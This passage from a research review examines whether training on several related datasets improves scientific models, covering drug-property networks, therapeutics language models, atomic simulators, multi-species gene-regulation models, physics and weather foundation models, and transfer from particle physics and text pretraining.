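| Solubility | 0.676 → 0.689 | 0.692 → 0.662 | 0.686 → 0.684 |

Joint training on the same set of assays helped some networks and harmed others. It improved four of Chemprop's five scores but only one of KPGT's, and that gain was well within the margin of error. On breakdown by rat liver extract, Chemprop trained on that assay alone scored higher than all three joint networks, though its lead over the joint KERMT was within the margin of error. KPGT trained on that assay alone scored higher still. *Evaluation of multi-target deep neural network models for compound potency prediction* notes that deep networks haven't consistently beaten simpler methods on the related problem of predicting how strongly a molecule acts on its target.

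Joint training worked better on Merck's own data, which covered 30 assays and about 800,000 molecules. The researchers trained on older molecules and tested on newer ones, as a company would in practice. Joint training didn't significantly lower KERMT's score on any of the five assays they compared in detail, and it raised the score for predicting how easily molecules cross a layer of cells from 0.641 to 0.712. Among the jointly trained networks, KERMT was clearly the best on 18 of the 30 assays. Its advantage over Chemprop was largest on assays with a lot of data.

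Adrian and colleagues note that Merck's assays overlap and correlate with one another more than the public ones do, which fits the earlier findings about OX1 and OX2. But the Merck dataset is also much larger, so they can't separate the effect of related assays from the effect of more data. They suspect that KPGT and KERMT responded differently because of how each was pretrained, but they didn't test this.

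Pretraining on unlabelled molecules didn't replace training on related assays. On Merck's data, the pretrained models KERMT and KPGT, when trained on one assay at a time, each clearly beat Chemprop on only one of five assays. Chemprop had no pretraining but was trained on the assays jointly. In Collobert and Weston's language experiments, by contrast, unlabelled text helped much more than extra labelled tasks. Pretraining KERMT on Merck's own molecules instead of the public collection didn't improve its average score, even though Merck's molecules were more similar to the test molecules. Merck's collection was less than a tenth the size of the public one, so the loss of data may have offset the greater similarity.

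Adding more assays improved KERMT only slightly and usually left Chemprop the same or marginally worse. The steady improvement that Ramsundar and colleagues found in 2015 therefore does not always occur.

### Therapeutics language models

Developers can also write assays as questions for a language model, which lets one model handle molecules, proteins and the names of diseases. For *Tx-LLM*, Zambrano Chaves, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google language model on 66 drug development tasks. In experiments with the smaller of two versions, training on datasets with biological sequences such as proteins improved predictions for small molecules, which is evidence of transfer between quite different kinds of drug data. But the model tended to do worse than specialist models on tasks where the only input was a molecule's structure written as text.

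Its successor did better. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) report in *TxGemma* that their largest model, with 27 billion weights, beat the best published specialist on 26 of the same 66 tasks. On 50 of the 66, it either beat the specialist or came within 10% of it. As with AlphaGenome, these comparisons don't measure transfer.

TxGemma also had mixed results against MolE, a joint model that covers only small molecules. TxGemma scored better on 10 of 13 yes-or-no tasks, but MolE scored better on all nine tasks that require a number, such as how long a drug stays in the body. TxGemma answers those questions by choosing from a set of numbered ranges, which may put it at a disadvantage.

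Better evidence of transfer comes from comparing TxGemma with Gemma-2, the language model its developers started from. They fine-tuned both to predict serious side effects in clinical trials from a drug's structure. TxGemma matched Gemma-2's performance with less than a tenth of the fine-tuning data, so its earlier training on other drug tasks helped. The advantage shrank when both models also received a written description of the trial.

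Broadening the training further made the model worse at drug tasks. The developers trained a chat version on 30% drug data and 70% general instructions, and its median score on the 66 tasks was about 11% lower. Because the total amount of training was the same, the chat version was trained on much less drug data. That alone may explain the drop, without any interference between the two kinds of data.

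### Crystals, molecules and surfaces

Joint training can also help models that simulate atoms. These models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them, which would otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained a network called MACE on 100 million arrangements of atoms in inorganic crystals. They then trained it on crystals, molecules and surfaces together, with a separate output layer for each dataset, much as a drug network has one for each assay.

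The table compares the crystal output's errors before and after this joint training. Both versions have the same design and size.

| Prediction | Error, crystals only | Error, after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Energies of molecules (kcal/mol) | 24.90 | 11.23 |
| Energies of different forms of ice (meV) | 144.57 | 11.23 |
| Binding of molecules to metal surfaces (eV) | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Resistance of crystals to compression (GPa) | 11.50 | 12.49 |
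| Heat conduction in crystals (W/mK) | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The crystal output didn't train on the molecular datasets directly, so any effect they had on it must have come through the shared layers. The joint version did much better on molecules and ice and slightly worse on crystals. It also had more training in total, and the researchers didn't test a version that was trained for the extra time on crystals alone.

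They had also redesigned MACE so that chemical elements share more of its weights. The older design used separate weights for each element in some steps, which limited how far data on one element could improve predictions for another. When trained on crystal data alone, the new design cut the error on molecules from 64.15 to 24.90. But the new network was also larger and differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing weights.

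Batatia and colleagues also tested UMA, the family of atomic models in which joint training had harmed small networks but helped large ones. UMA takes the dataset type as an input and can adjust most of its layers to match. With its crystal setting, the larger UMA model had an error of 52.89 on the same molecules, even though it had trained on far more molecular data than MACE. Batatia and colleagues suggest that a network shares more between datasets when its design limits how differently it can process them. But with its molecular setting, UMA's error was only 4.49, compared with 8.44 for MACE's molecular output, which had trained on 1% of the same molecular dataset. UMA's weaker transfer between settings therefore matters mainly for simulations that combine different kinds of matter, such as molecules reacting on a metal surface, where no single setting fits the whole system.

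## Does training on several species improve models of gene regulation?

Adding mouse DNA to the training data usually makes models of human gene regulation slightly more accurate, with the clearest gains in predicting gene activity. Wider mixtures of species have more varied effects, which depend on how closely related the species are and how large the model is.

### How a network predicts gene activity from DNA

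Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different genes. Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell uses, and how much. Much of it depends on transcription factors, proteins that bind to short patterns of DNA letters called motifs. Motifs are found in a gene's promoter, the stretch where the gene begins, and in enhancers, which can be tens of thousands of letters away.

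Some experiments on gene regulation measure accessibility. Others locate histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. These marks differ between active and silent regions. A third kind of experiment measures expression, the amount of RNA that a cell copies from each gene. One such method, CAGE, reads only the starting end of each RNA copy. An experiment on one tissue or cell type produces a signal track, which gives a value for each position along the genome.

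The network that Kelley trained on human and mouse DNA reads 131,072 letters at a time. Its first layers slide small pattern detectors along the sequence and merge neighbouring positions, leaving 1,024 positions that each cover 128 letters. Further layers pass information between distant positions, so an enhancer can influence the prediction for a gene far away. The final layer predicts one number per track at each position. Researchers can estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the network's predictions for the DNA with and without the mutation.

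### Why a mouse adds more than another person

A new experiment on human cells adds labels, but for DNA the network has already been trained on. Sequencing more people hardly helps, because human genomes differ only slightly from one another. If a network has been trained on too few combinations of motifs, another species' DNA can provide new ones.

Training on another species helps only if its cells read DNA in a similar way. The motifs that transcription factors bind change little over long periods of evolution, since a change would affect thousands of binding sites at once. Regulatory DNA changes much faster. *Evolutionary transfer learning enables organism-wide inference of mammalian enhancer landscapes* (Qiu, Daza and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with mice that carry human chromosome 21. The liver cells of these mice read the human chromosome almost exactly as human liver cells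 do.

Chao, Magzoub and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, compared training on more genomes of one species with training on genomes of other species. Yeast has only 12 million letters of DNA, so training data are scarce. The team trained networks on four collections of genomes to fill in hidden letters, and tested them on yeast chromosomes left out of training.

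Networks trained on one yeast genome, or on 80 strains of the same species, memorised too much of their training data. Training on 165 related species gave the lowest error, lower than training on 1,341 species from across the fungal kingdom. The 165 species also gave the best results with other network designs. The largest collection may have done worse because many yeast motifs are missing or different in distant fungi.

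Chao and colleagues then fine-tuned the best network on measurements of yeast gene activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with measured activity, compared with 0.74 for a network of the same design trained from random weights. But the team compared the four collections only on filling in letters, so a different mixture might be better for predicting gene activity.

Foreign DNA inside yeast cells is another source of new sequences. The yeast's own proteins read this DNA, so the network doesn't have to learn a second species' rules of gene regulation. Mandl and Orenstein (*ExoShorkie*, 2026) trained Chao and colleagues' model further on measurements from yeast carrying foreign DNA and report significantly better predictions.

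### Kelley's human and mouse models

Kelley used 6,956 signal tracks from human and mouse cells. He trained one network on human data, one on mouse data and one on both, all with the same design and settings. He kept related human and mouse regions in the same data split to prevent leakage.

| Signals | Species | Datasets that improved | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression (CAGE) | Human | 94% | +0.013 |
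| Expression (CAGE) | Mouse | 98% | +0.026 |
| Accessibility, histone marks and protein binding | Human | 55% | Smaller |
| Accessibility, histone marks and protein binding | Mouse | 96% | Smaller |

Joint training improved predictions of gene expression consistently but only slightly. If a dataset's correlation rose from 0.600 to 0.613, the predictions would explain 37.6% of the variation instead of 36.0%. For the other human signals, joint training helped only slightly more often than it hurt. Mouse predictions improved more, perhaps because laboratories have studied human cells more thoroughly.

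Kelley suggests that expression benefited most because it is harder to predict. It varies over a much wider range than the other signals and often depends on distant DNA. The joint network made more use of activating stretches of DNA more than 10,000 letters away from a gene, which fits this explanation.

Joint training slightly worsened predictions of H3K9me3, a histone mark found on silenced DNA. Much of that DNA consists of repeated sequences, which differ between humans and mice. Two cancer cell lines, K562 and MCF-7, were also overrepresented among the human datasets that did worse. These lines may have no close mouse equivalent, and their DNA has mutated away from the standard human genome that the network takes as input. Datasets that did better with training on one species tended to do so again when Kelley repeated the training, so the exceptions weren't just noise.

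The mouse data added both new sequences and new labels. To find out which mattered, Kelley trained more networks with fewer human tracks. Even removing half of them didn't make predictions worse, so the network already had more than enough labels for its human DNA. He concludes that the gain depended on the new sequences. The evidence is indirect, because he removed human labels rather than mouse ones, but it fits the yeast results.

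The two species' regulatory rules were similar enough for the network's mouse outputs to predict activity in human genes. Across three matched tissues and cell types, the correlation with measured human expression was 0.75 for the human outputs and 0.73 for the mouse outputs. Much of this agreement came from genes that are highly active, or barely active, in every tissue. When Kelley looked only at how each gene's activity differed from its own average, the mouse outputs' correlation fell to 0.40.

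Training on mouse data lets researchers study cell types they can measure in mice but not in people. Kelley used tracks from 85 groups of mouse cells to predict the effects of human mutations. The predictions for mouse heart muscle cells agreed best with the known effects of mutations in human heart and skeletal muscle. Some mouse tracks, including ones from embryonic hearts, added information that the human tracks lacked. A model trained only on human data would lack this information even if it predicted human signals just as accurately.

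### From Enformer to AlphaGenome

Later models also combined human and mouse data. Enformer (2021), which Kelley helped develop, reads about 200,000 letters of DNA and makes a prediction for every 128. Its successor, Borzoi, reads about 500,000 and makes a prediction for every 32. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* (Maillard, Demars and Mourad, 2026) applies Enformer to livestock, for which far fewer measurements exist.

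AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 human tracks or 1,128 mouse tracks, many of them at single-letter resolution. Avsec and colleagues report that it won or tied on 25 of 26 mutation tests and beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 tests of predicting signals in unseen DNA. The size of its lead varied. For example, it predicted differences in expression between cell types 14.7% better than Borzoi, but one kind of accessibility signal only 1.6% better than the specialist model ChromBPNet.

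On a test of predicting whether rare mutations disrupt splicing, AlphaGenome scored 0.51, below Pangolin, a splicing specialist (0.54), but above SpliceAI (0.49). A model that ranks every disruptive mutation above every harmless one would score 1. AlphaGenome was the best model on the other six splicing tests.

These results don't show how much the mouse data contributed, and none of the ablations in the main paper removes them. The ablations do test whether training on one kind of measurement improves predictions of another. Accessibility data alone were enough to predict how mutations change accessibility, but predictions of how mutations change expression benefited from all the groups of signals, including splicing and histone marks.

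Leaving out one group of data at a time usually worsened predictions only slightly, which suggests that the groups contain much of the same information. Avsec and colleagues also added the groups one after another. Adding a signal's own data improved predictions of that signal the most. Predictions of mutation effects improved most with the first expression and accessibility data, and less with each later addition.

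Other design choices also mattered. AlphaGenome did best when it trained on the full million letters, and single-letter detail improved its splicing predictions. In a final stage, the developers trained one network to copy the predictions of several others on randomly mutated DNA. Without the random mutations, its score for predicting whether a mutation raises or lowers a gene's activity fell by 0.06. AlphaGenome beat Borzoi on this task by about 0.05 (0.80 against 0.75), so this technique alone could account for the whole lead.

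High average scores can also hide a drawback of joint training. In the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain that many regulatory patterns are common to most cell types. A network can lower its total error by learning these well while neglecting the patterns that distinguish cell types, especially closely related ones. They recommend testing models separately on DNA that cell types use differently.

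### A small model for 13 species

Yang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Improving spliced alignment by modeling splice sites with deep learning*, found that joint training made a splice-site model less accurate. In human DNA, over 98% of introns, the stretches that splicing removes, begin with the letters GT, and over 99% end with AG. But these pairs occur hundreds of millions of times in the genome, and only about 0.1% are real splice sites. The model reads 202 letters around each pair and estimates whether that pair is a real splice site.

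A model trained only on mouse data was almost as accurate on human DNA as one trained on human data, but accuracy fell quickly as the evolutionary distance between the training and test species grew. For example, a model trained only on mosquito data did much better on fruit flies than on humans.

They then trained one model on 13 vertebrate and insect genomes. It was less accurate than models trained on the individual species, though more accurate on human DNA than a model trained only on an insect. For species in the joint training set, such as the mouse and fruit fly, this result is negative transfer. Human DNA wasn't in the set, so the joint model's lower accuracy on it than the human model's isn't evidence of interference. A vertebrate-only model and an insect-only model were also slightly more accurate than the joint model on their own groups.

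The developers kept the network to 7,026 weights to make it fast, so it may have had too little capacity for all 13 species. The species also differ in ways that matter for the task, since mammals and birds have a type of splice site, rich in the letters G and C, that the researchers didn't find in fish or insects.

Yang and colleagues still chose the joint model because its convenience outweighed the small loss. They wanted to find genes in newly sequenced species, which usually lack reliable labels for training a specialist model. The joint model remained accurate on a frog and a ray, although its training data included no amphibians, sharks or rays.

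### Adding dozens or hundreds of species

Boshar, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale*, also found that training on many species worked poorly for a small model. They pretrained three sizes of their model, Nucleotide Transformer v3, to fill in hidden letters in DNA from all domains of life. They then trained it on about 16,000 signal tracks and gene labels from 24 animals and plants. The smallest version, with 8 million weights, got worse on several tracks, so they completed this stage only for the versions with 100 million and 650 million.

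After further training on Borzoi's human and mouse data, the largest version beat Borzoi by up to 3% on most kinds of signal. It was up to 0.5% worse on RNA-seq, a measure of gene expression, which Boshar and colleagues attribute to a compromise between tasks. The two models differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of using more species. That effect was small on average in the matched pairs of genome models from Ledneva and colleagues.

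The 24-species training also improved results on cattle and tomato tracks, although it included no tracks from either species. But this was also the model's first training on measured signals, so the benefit may have come from the measurements rather than the number of species. In plants, pretraining seems particularly useful for distant relatives of the training species. *PlantCAD2* reports that accessibility models trained from scratch worked well on close relatives but much less well on distant ones, while a model pretrained on flowering plants stayed accurate on both.

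Pretraining on DNA alone helped Nucleotide Transformer v3 much more with locating the parts of genes than with predicting signals. Nagai and colleagues offer a likely reason. Many different sequences can do the same regulatory job, and the few letters that matter are surrounded by many that don't, so a network trained to fill in letters mostly learns to predict the background. *SPACE* (2025) argues that sharing layers across all species is another weakness, because those layers miss the regulatory rules specific to each one.

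Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of adding sequences from other species without measuring accessibility in those species. They measured accessibility in mouse embryos, found the matching stretches of DNA in up to 240 other mammals, and labelled those stretches with the mouse values. This increased the training set from 300,000 to 58.5 million sequences. Accuracy on held-out mouse DNA improved but levelled off at about 32 species, and the main effect was that the model learned faster.

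The benefit was larger for predictions in other mammals. Around *Afp*, a gene active in the fetal liver, a model trained only on mouse DNA predicted an average of 1.2 liver enhancers per species across 136 mammals, while a model trained on 32 species predicted 4.6. Some of this increase may result directly from the training method, which taught the model to give the same answer for matching stretches of DNA across species.

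Measurements from human fetal liver, which weren't in the training data, provided a better test. The 32-species model predicted that some stretches of DNA are liver enhancers only in humans and others only in mice. In human liver cells, the first group was 8.8 times as accessible as the second. The model could also distinguish liver enhancers from blood-cell enhancers in human DNA that has no mouse counterpart.

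## Does training across physical systems and Earth data help?

Training on varied data has improved forecasts of the atmosphere, but results for other physical systems are much less consistent. Pretraining on a range of equations makes a model better at some new equations and worse at others. Pretraining on particle collisions can help a model with molecules, but that advantage disappeared once the model had plenty of molecular data and training time.

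### What different physical systems have in common

A partial differential equation describes how something that varies over space changes with time. The rate of change at each point depends on conditions at that point and just around it.

Suppose a row of five cells of still water contains 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 grams of dye. If diffusion moves 10% of each cell's dye to each neighbour per step, the cells contain 0, 1, 8, 1 and 0 grams after one step. The total is conserved, meaning it stays at 10 grams, because dye that leaves one cell enters another. If the water then flows one cell to the right, it carries the dye with it (transport), and the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 8 and 1. Waves follow a different rule, in which a disturbed surface overshoots its resting level and swings back.

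Conventional programs repeat such steps over millions of cells, which can take a lot of computation. A learned simulator is a neural network that learns the steps from examples. It takes a few recent states of the system and predicts the next one. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input, so its errors can build up.

Training on one physical system might help a model with others because many equations combine terms for the same few processes. For example, diffusion appears in equations for spreading populations, reacting chemicals and viscous fluids. Masliaev, Markov and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Neural Operators through Multiphysics Pretraining*, list transport, diffusion and oscillation as patterns that many equations share.

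A network can sometimes reuse one of these ingredients directly. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) splits a fluid simulator into parts, one of which handles convection, meaning transport by the flow itself. The paper reports that a convection part trained on a compressible fluid sped up learning for an incompressible one, and vice versa.

### The case for breadth

Researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York and Polymathic AI, which develops scientific models, recently built two models designed to share learning across many systems. One of them, Walrus, covers fluids and fluid-like systems, according to Kertai in *Training AI Models to Transfer Knowledge Across Physical Systems*. The researchers hope that patterns from small systems, such as bacteria moving through a liquid, will help it predict the behavior of gas and plasma in exploding stars.

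The other model, AION-1, covers astronomy. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five sky surveys. The data include 39 modalities, such as images, brightness measurements and spectra, which record how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. AION-1 converts the data into tokens and learns to predict hidden tokens from visible ones. For example, it might learn to predict a galaxy's spectrum from its image.

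Parker and colleagues report that AION-1 can relate kinds of measurement that never appeared together in its training data, and that it can compete with ordinary supervised models that use orders of magnitude more labelled data. These abilities would be very useful to astronomers, but they don't show how much AION-1 gained from training on stars and galaxies together, or on more than one survey.

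Smaller experiments compare the same network design with and without pretraining. Masliaev and colleagues pretrained networks on one set of equations, froze the core, and retrained only the layers that handle a new problem's inputs and outputs. In some tests, the new problem was a pretraining equation with transport added. In another, they pretrained on transport and on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, then tested on reacting and diffusing chemicals. For the three designs they trained both ways, average error was 24% to 31% lower with pretraining than with training from scratch. They combined the results of these tests, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from transfer between quite different equations.

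*RD-JEPA* (2026) tests transfer within one family, reaction–diffusion equations. Its network learned from five of these equations, then adapted to three others using 1, 5 or 10 simulations of each. The pretrained network had a lower average error than the same network without pretraining in all nine combinations of equation and number of simulations. Both networks had the same target data and number of updates.

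Training on one material can also help a model with a very different one. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network learned to predict how objects deform. With 512 examples of steel, its error was 17.7% after pretraining on rubber and 59.9% when starting from random weights. Without the rubber data, it needed 4,096 examples of steel to do as well. Pretraining on steel also helped with rubber, cutting the error from 67.2% to 23.4%.

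### PhysBiasBench

A much larger test found that such gains aren't reliable. Chu, Liu and colleagues introduced PhysBiasBench in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026). It covers eight equations, including ones for a spreading population (Fisher–KPP), two reacting chemicals (Gray–Scott), several fluid flows and a wave.

Chu and colleagues tested five network designs, each in four versions: one trained from scratch and three pretrained ones of different sizes. They combined these with three training mixtures, 25 test conditions and five ways of measuring error over time:

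5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 25 × 5 = 60,000 measurements

Each model was given five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten. The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true frames, divided by the size of the true frames. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zero everywhere scores 1. One pretrained model scored 1.33 on waves, which is worse than forecasting zero everywhere.

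To measure transfer, the researchers compared a pretrained version of each design with a version of the same size trained from scratch. They expressed the gain as a percentage of the second version's error.

Pretraining made the model worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of five designs with eight equations (37.5%), and the average gain was −2.3%. The table shows some of the larger effects.

| Design | Equation | Gain from pretraining |
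|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Fluid flow that gradually dies down | +38% |
| GPhyT | Fluid flow that gradually dies down | +20% |
| GPhyT | Fisher–KPP | −64% |
| Poseidon | Fisher–KPP | −199% |

The negative average can mislead because it depends on one result. Poseidon's error on Fisher–KPP nearly tripled, and without that pair the average gain would be about +2.7%. One loss can outweigh many gains because a gain can't exceed 100%, the point at which error reaches zero, while a loss has no limit. Fisher–KPP was also the easiest equation for most models, with a median error of 0.011 under familiar conditions, so even a tripled error may be small in absolute terms.

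The harm was also concentrated in one design, MPP, which pretraining made worse on six of the eight equations. Among the other 32 pairs, there were nine losses. Overall, pretraining helped more often than it hurt, but a developer couldn't count on it to help with any particular equation.

Chu and colleagues call these models "conditional" rather than universal generalists because a model can handle many systems, but how well it does so depends on the equation, the starting state, the speed of change and the length of the forecast. A single average score hides these differences. For example, DPOT had the lowest average error on the first predicted frame (0.019) and Poseidon the highest (0.072), but DPOT's errors grew faster. Its average error over ten frames was 4.3 times its first-frame error, compared with 2.1 times for Poseidon.

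Accuracy depended heavily on how fast the simulations changed between frames. The researchers trained the models on simulations that skipped ahead by two, three or four frames at a time, then tested them on steps of one or five. For waves, the error was about nine times as high as under the training conditions. Compared with their own results under those conditions, larger pretrained models lost more accuracy than small ones or models trained from scratch. Much of their gain seems to have been specific to the conditions they trained on.

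Larger models weren't consistently better either. The largest pretrained version was the best of the three sizes in 23 of the 40 pairs, but error fell with each increase in size in only 18.

These results don't show whether variety in the pretraining data helped or hurt, because the researchers only compared pretraining with no pretraining. The amount of target data may explain why the results were worse than *RD-JEPA*'s. PhysBiasBench has up to 600 training simulations per equation, while the network in *RD-JEPA* had at most ten. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) likewise reports that pretraining on related equations hurt performance once there was enough data on the target equation.

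### What Aurora gained from each kind of data

Aurora is a learned simulator that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the last two. Its first layers convert datasets with different variables, altitudes and resolutions into a common three-dimensional format, so a single network can learn from all of them.

The pretraining data included reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining old observations with a modern forecasting model. They also included forecasts, which add plausible weather that didn't necessarily happen, and decades of simulated weather from climate models.

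Besides the 54% average improvement for air pollution, Bodnar and colleagues found an average improvement of 25% for high-resolution weather forecasts from pretraining rather than training from scratch. The high-resolution data go back only to 2016, so a network trained on them alone has few years to learn from.

Aurora also matched or beat GraphCast, a weather model pretrained on a single reanalysis, on 94% of targets. But Aurora has 1.3 billion weights to GraphCast's 37 million, so its more varied training data is only one possible reason.

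The supplement to the Aurora paper tests the effect of varied training data more directly. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained five versions of the same network, each on a different collection of data, for the same number of steps, and tested them without fine-tuning. The table shows how well each version predicted 2021 weather as recorded in ERA5, a European reanalysis.

| Pretraining data | Result |
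|---|---|
| ERA5 alone | Baseline |
| ERA5 and two climate simulations | Better on almost everything except temperature near the ground |
| The same, plus European forecasts | Better still on most surface measures, with smaller gains at some altitudes |
| ERA5, climate simulations, and other data chosen to cover the whole atmosphere | Best overall |
| All ten datasets | Often worse than ERA5 alone |

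The middle three results are good evidence of positive transfer. Each version trained on 4.8 million examples, but ERA5 has only about 368,000 time steps, so the version trained on ERA5 alone went through it about 13 times. The other versions replaced some of those repeats with new data. They predicted ERA5 better despite training on it less, even though the climate simulations were less accurate than ERA5.

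The benefit was greatest for extreme weather. On a separate test with data from 2022, the more varied collections cut errors on extreme values near the surface by up to 35%. Bodnar and colleagues suggest that simulations contain more rare events than the historical record does. The third and fourth collections also caused some negative transfer, making humidity predictions for the same year significantly worse at some altitudes, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

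They offer two explanations for the poor result with all ten datasets. Some of the added data may have been a poor match for the test, since one dataset had a much lower resolution and another covered little of the upper atmosphere. Or the network may have needed more training, since the ten datasets have about 11 million time steps, more than twice the number of training examples. But the third collection improved the results with about 7.5 million time steps, so poorly matched data is the more likely explanation.

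The experiment shows that a developer has to choose additional data carefully, even when all of it describes the weather. The researchers added datasets in groups, so the results don't reveal what each one contributed.

### One atmosphere and many equations

Aurora's datasets may transfer better than unrelated equations do because they all describe the same atmosphere. The mountains, coastlines and gravity are the same in every dataset, and air pressure affects wind in the same way. In the earlier example with two averages, a rough climate simulation would be a noisy source whose true average is close to the target's.

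When physical systems follow unrelated equations, similar inputs can require different predictions. A smooth bump in the middle of an image will flatten if it is dye in still water, grow and spread if it is a population with room to expand, and send out ripples if it is a raised patch of water. A network trained on all three has to infer from a few frames which equation applies, and what it learns about one system may be wrong for another.

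This explanation is an inference from separate studies. Aurora and the models in PhysBiasBench differ in size, design and data, and neither study varied how closely related the systems were while holding everything else fixed. The closest thing to a test is a preliminary experiment in *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025). Compared with separate training, mixing variants of one equation raised the average error by 80%, while mixing three unlike equations raised it by up to 5,000%. This fits the explanation, but also shows that training on closely related systems together can increase error.

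Relatedness is hard to judge in advance. Rubber stretches far more than steel, yet pretraining on rubber helped more than pretraining on a different geometry.

### From particle collisions to neutrinos

OmniLearned is a particle-physics model pretrained on more than a billion jets from particle collisions. It treats each jet as an unordered set of particles, each with a type and a list of measurements. This format also fits many other things, including the atoms in a molecule.

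In *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*, Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) applied it to simulated events from MINERvA, an experiment that studied how neutrinos hit atomic nuclei. These events have far less energy than the collisions in the pretraining data, and typically leave up to about ten detectable objects instead of about a hundred. The models had to estimate the energy released and identify events that produced particles called pions.

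The researchers tested OmniLearned and ParticleViT, another model pretrained on jets. Their main baselines were the same networks with random starting weights. They also tried simpler machine-learning methods, the fixed rules that physicists use to sort events, and BERT, a language model pretrained on text.

With the same amount of training on neutrino events, the networks pretrained on jets had lower errors than those that started from random weights. The final gains were small. Pretraining made both models marginally better at identifying most types of event. It also made OmniLearned's energy estimates more precise for events in which the neutrino passed little momentum to the nucleus, but made almost no difference to ParticleViT's.

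The most informative baseline is BERT, whose pretraining on text made no difference to its final accuracy at identifying events and didn't help with energy at all. The benefit of pretraining on jets therefore probably came from something that collisions and neutrino events share, not simply from starting with trained weights. However, the models learned from 6 million neutrino events, so the experiment doesn't show how much pretraining would help a new detector with little data.

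### From particle collisions to molecules

In *OmniMol*, Elsharkawy, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) adapted OmniLearned to a different science. They kept the main body of the network, replaced its input and output layers, and trained it to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, as MACE and UMA do. They compared it with a network of the same design that started from random weights.

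The table shows the average errors of the medium-sized model, which has 43 million weights. Each cell gives the error when the model is trained from scratch, then the error after pretraining on jets.

| Training on molecules | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 molecules | 11.58 → 8.18 | 99.8 → 72.9 |
| 4 million molecules, two passes | 62.34 → 28.31 | 298.6 → 128.6 |
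| 4 million molecules, full training | 1.34 → 1.44 | 15.7 → 17.0 |

With 100,000 molecules, pretraining on jets cut both errors by more than a quarter. After only two passes through the full dataset, it cut them by more than half. But with full training, which allowed up to 100 passes, the pretrained model was about 8% worse on both.

The smaller models, with about 2 million weights, gained less. With 100,000 molecules, their errors fell by 5% to 20%. In a version designed to conserve energy, pretraining improved the force predictions but raised the energy error by 20% after two passes.

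Elsharkawy and colleagues compare pretraining on jets to building a physical rule into a network, since both help most when data are limited. The 55% improvement after two passes through the training data is mainly evidence of faster learning, because both versions were still far from their final accuracy. The improvement with 100,000 molecules is more useful, because a chemist may have no more data than that.

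Their best model was trained without jets, so particle physics data did not contribute to its win over a transformer with a billion weights. eSEN, a specialist network of similar size, had less than half their model's error on forces (6.8 against 15.7).

It also isn't clear what the jets taught the network. Mikuni, who worked on all three projects, told Berkeley Lab that researchers don't fully understand why the transfer works. He suspects that any network first has to learn how its kind of data is structured, just as an image classifier has to learn what an image is before it can recognise a dog. Jets could have taught the network to handle sets of interacting objects in general. Elsharkawy and colleagues didn't compare this with pretraining on text or on artificial sets of points, so they can't tell whether the benefit came from particle physics or from practice with the data format.

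## Does language, or training across several sciences, help with molecules and sequences?

A network that starts from a language model's weights can learn chemical notation better than one that starts from random weights. But including more ordinary text in the later training has made such networks worse at chemistry. Training on several sciences together helps with some tasks but not others, and the most impressive win for a broad model was over a much smaller model.

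### How text might help

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of characters in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen left out. Biologists write DNA, RNA and proteins as strings of letters. A language model can process all of these as text, so developers often build scientific models by training an existing language model further on them.

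A model's earlier training on text might help because text states useful facts, such as which enzyme aspirin blocks. Learning to predict text may also build general-purpose circuits, such as ones that match opening and closing brackets, which SMILES also requires because it marks side branches with brackets. Or training on text may simply leave the weights at values from which further training goes smoothly, even if none of the model's knowledge of English is useful.

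These explanations lead to different predictions. Facts should help most with molecules and proteins that people have written about. General circuits should be useful even if the developer freezes them. Better starting weights should mostly save time, so their advantage should shrink with more data and training. The benefit of pretraining on particle jets shrank this way in Elsharkawy and colleagues' work on molecules.

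### Language models with most weights frozen

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on language gives a model general circuits that also work on other kinds of data. They froze most of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained only about 0.1% of its weights on each new task. The tasks included arithmetic on strings of bits, classifying images and sorting proteins by how they fold. The mostly frozen model did about as well as a transformer trained in full on each task, which may mean that layers trained on English could already do the necessary computation.

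Rothermel, Li and colleagues replied later that year, in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, that the result came from a poorly tuned learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a value that suits a frozen network can be a bad one when every weight changes. With proper tuning, the pretrained model matched or beat training from scratch on all their tasks, but only if they fine-tuned the whole model. So text pretraining still helped, but the frozen layers weren't good enough to use unchanged. Better starting weights explain this at least as well as circuits that already work on the new tasks.

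*Biology-Instructions* (2024) reports a worse result for a nearly frozen model. A Llama language model with 8 billion weights gave close to random answers after training on more than 3 million questions and answers about DNA, RNA and proteins. The training used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

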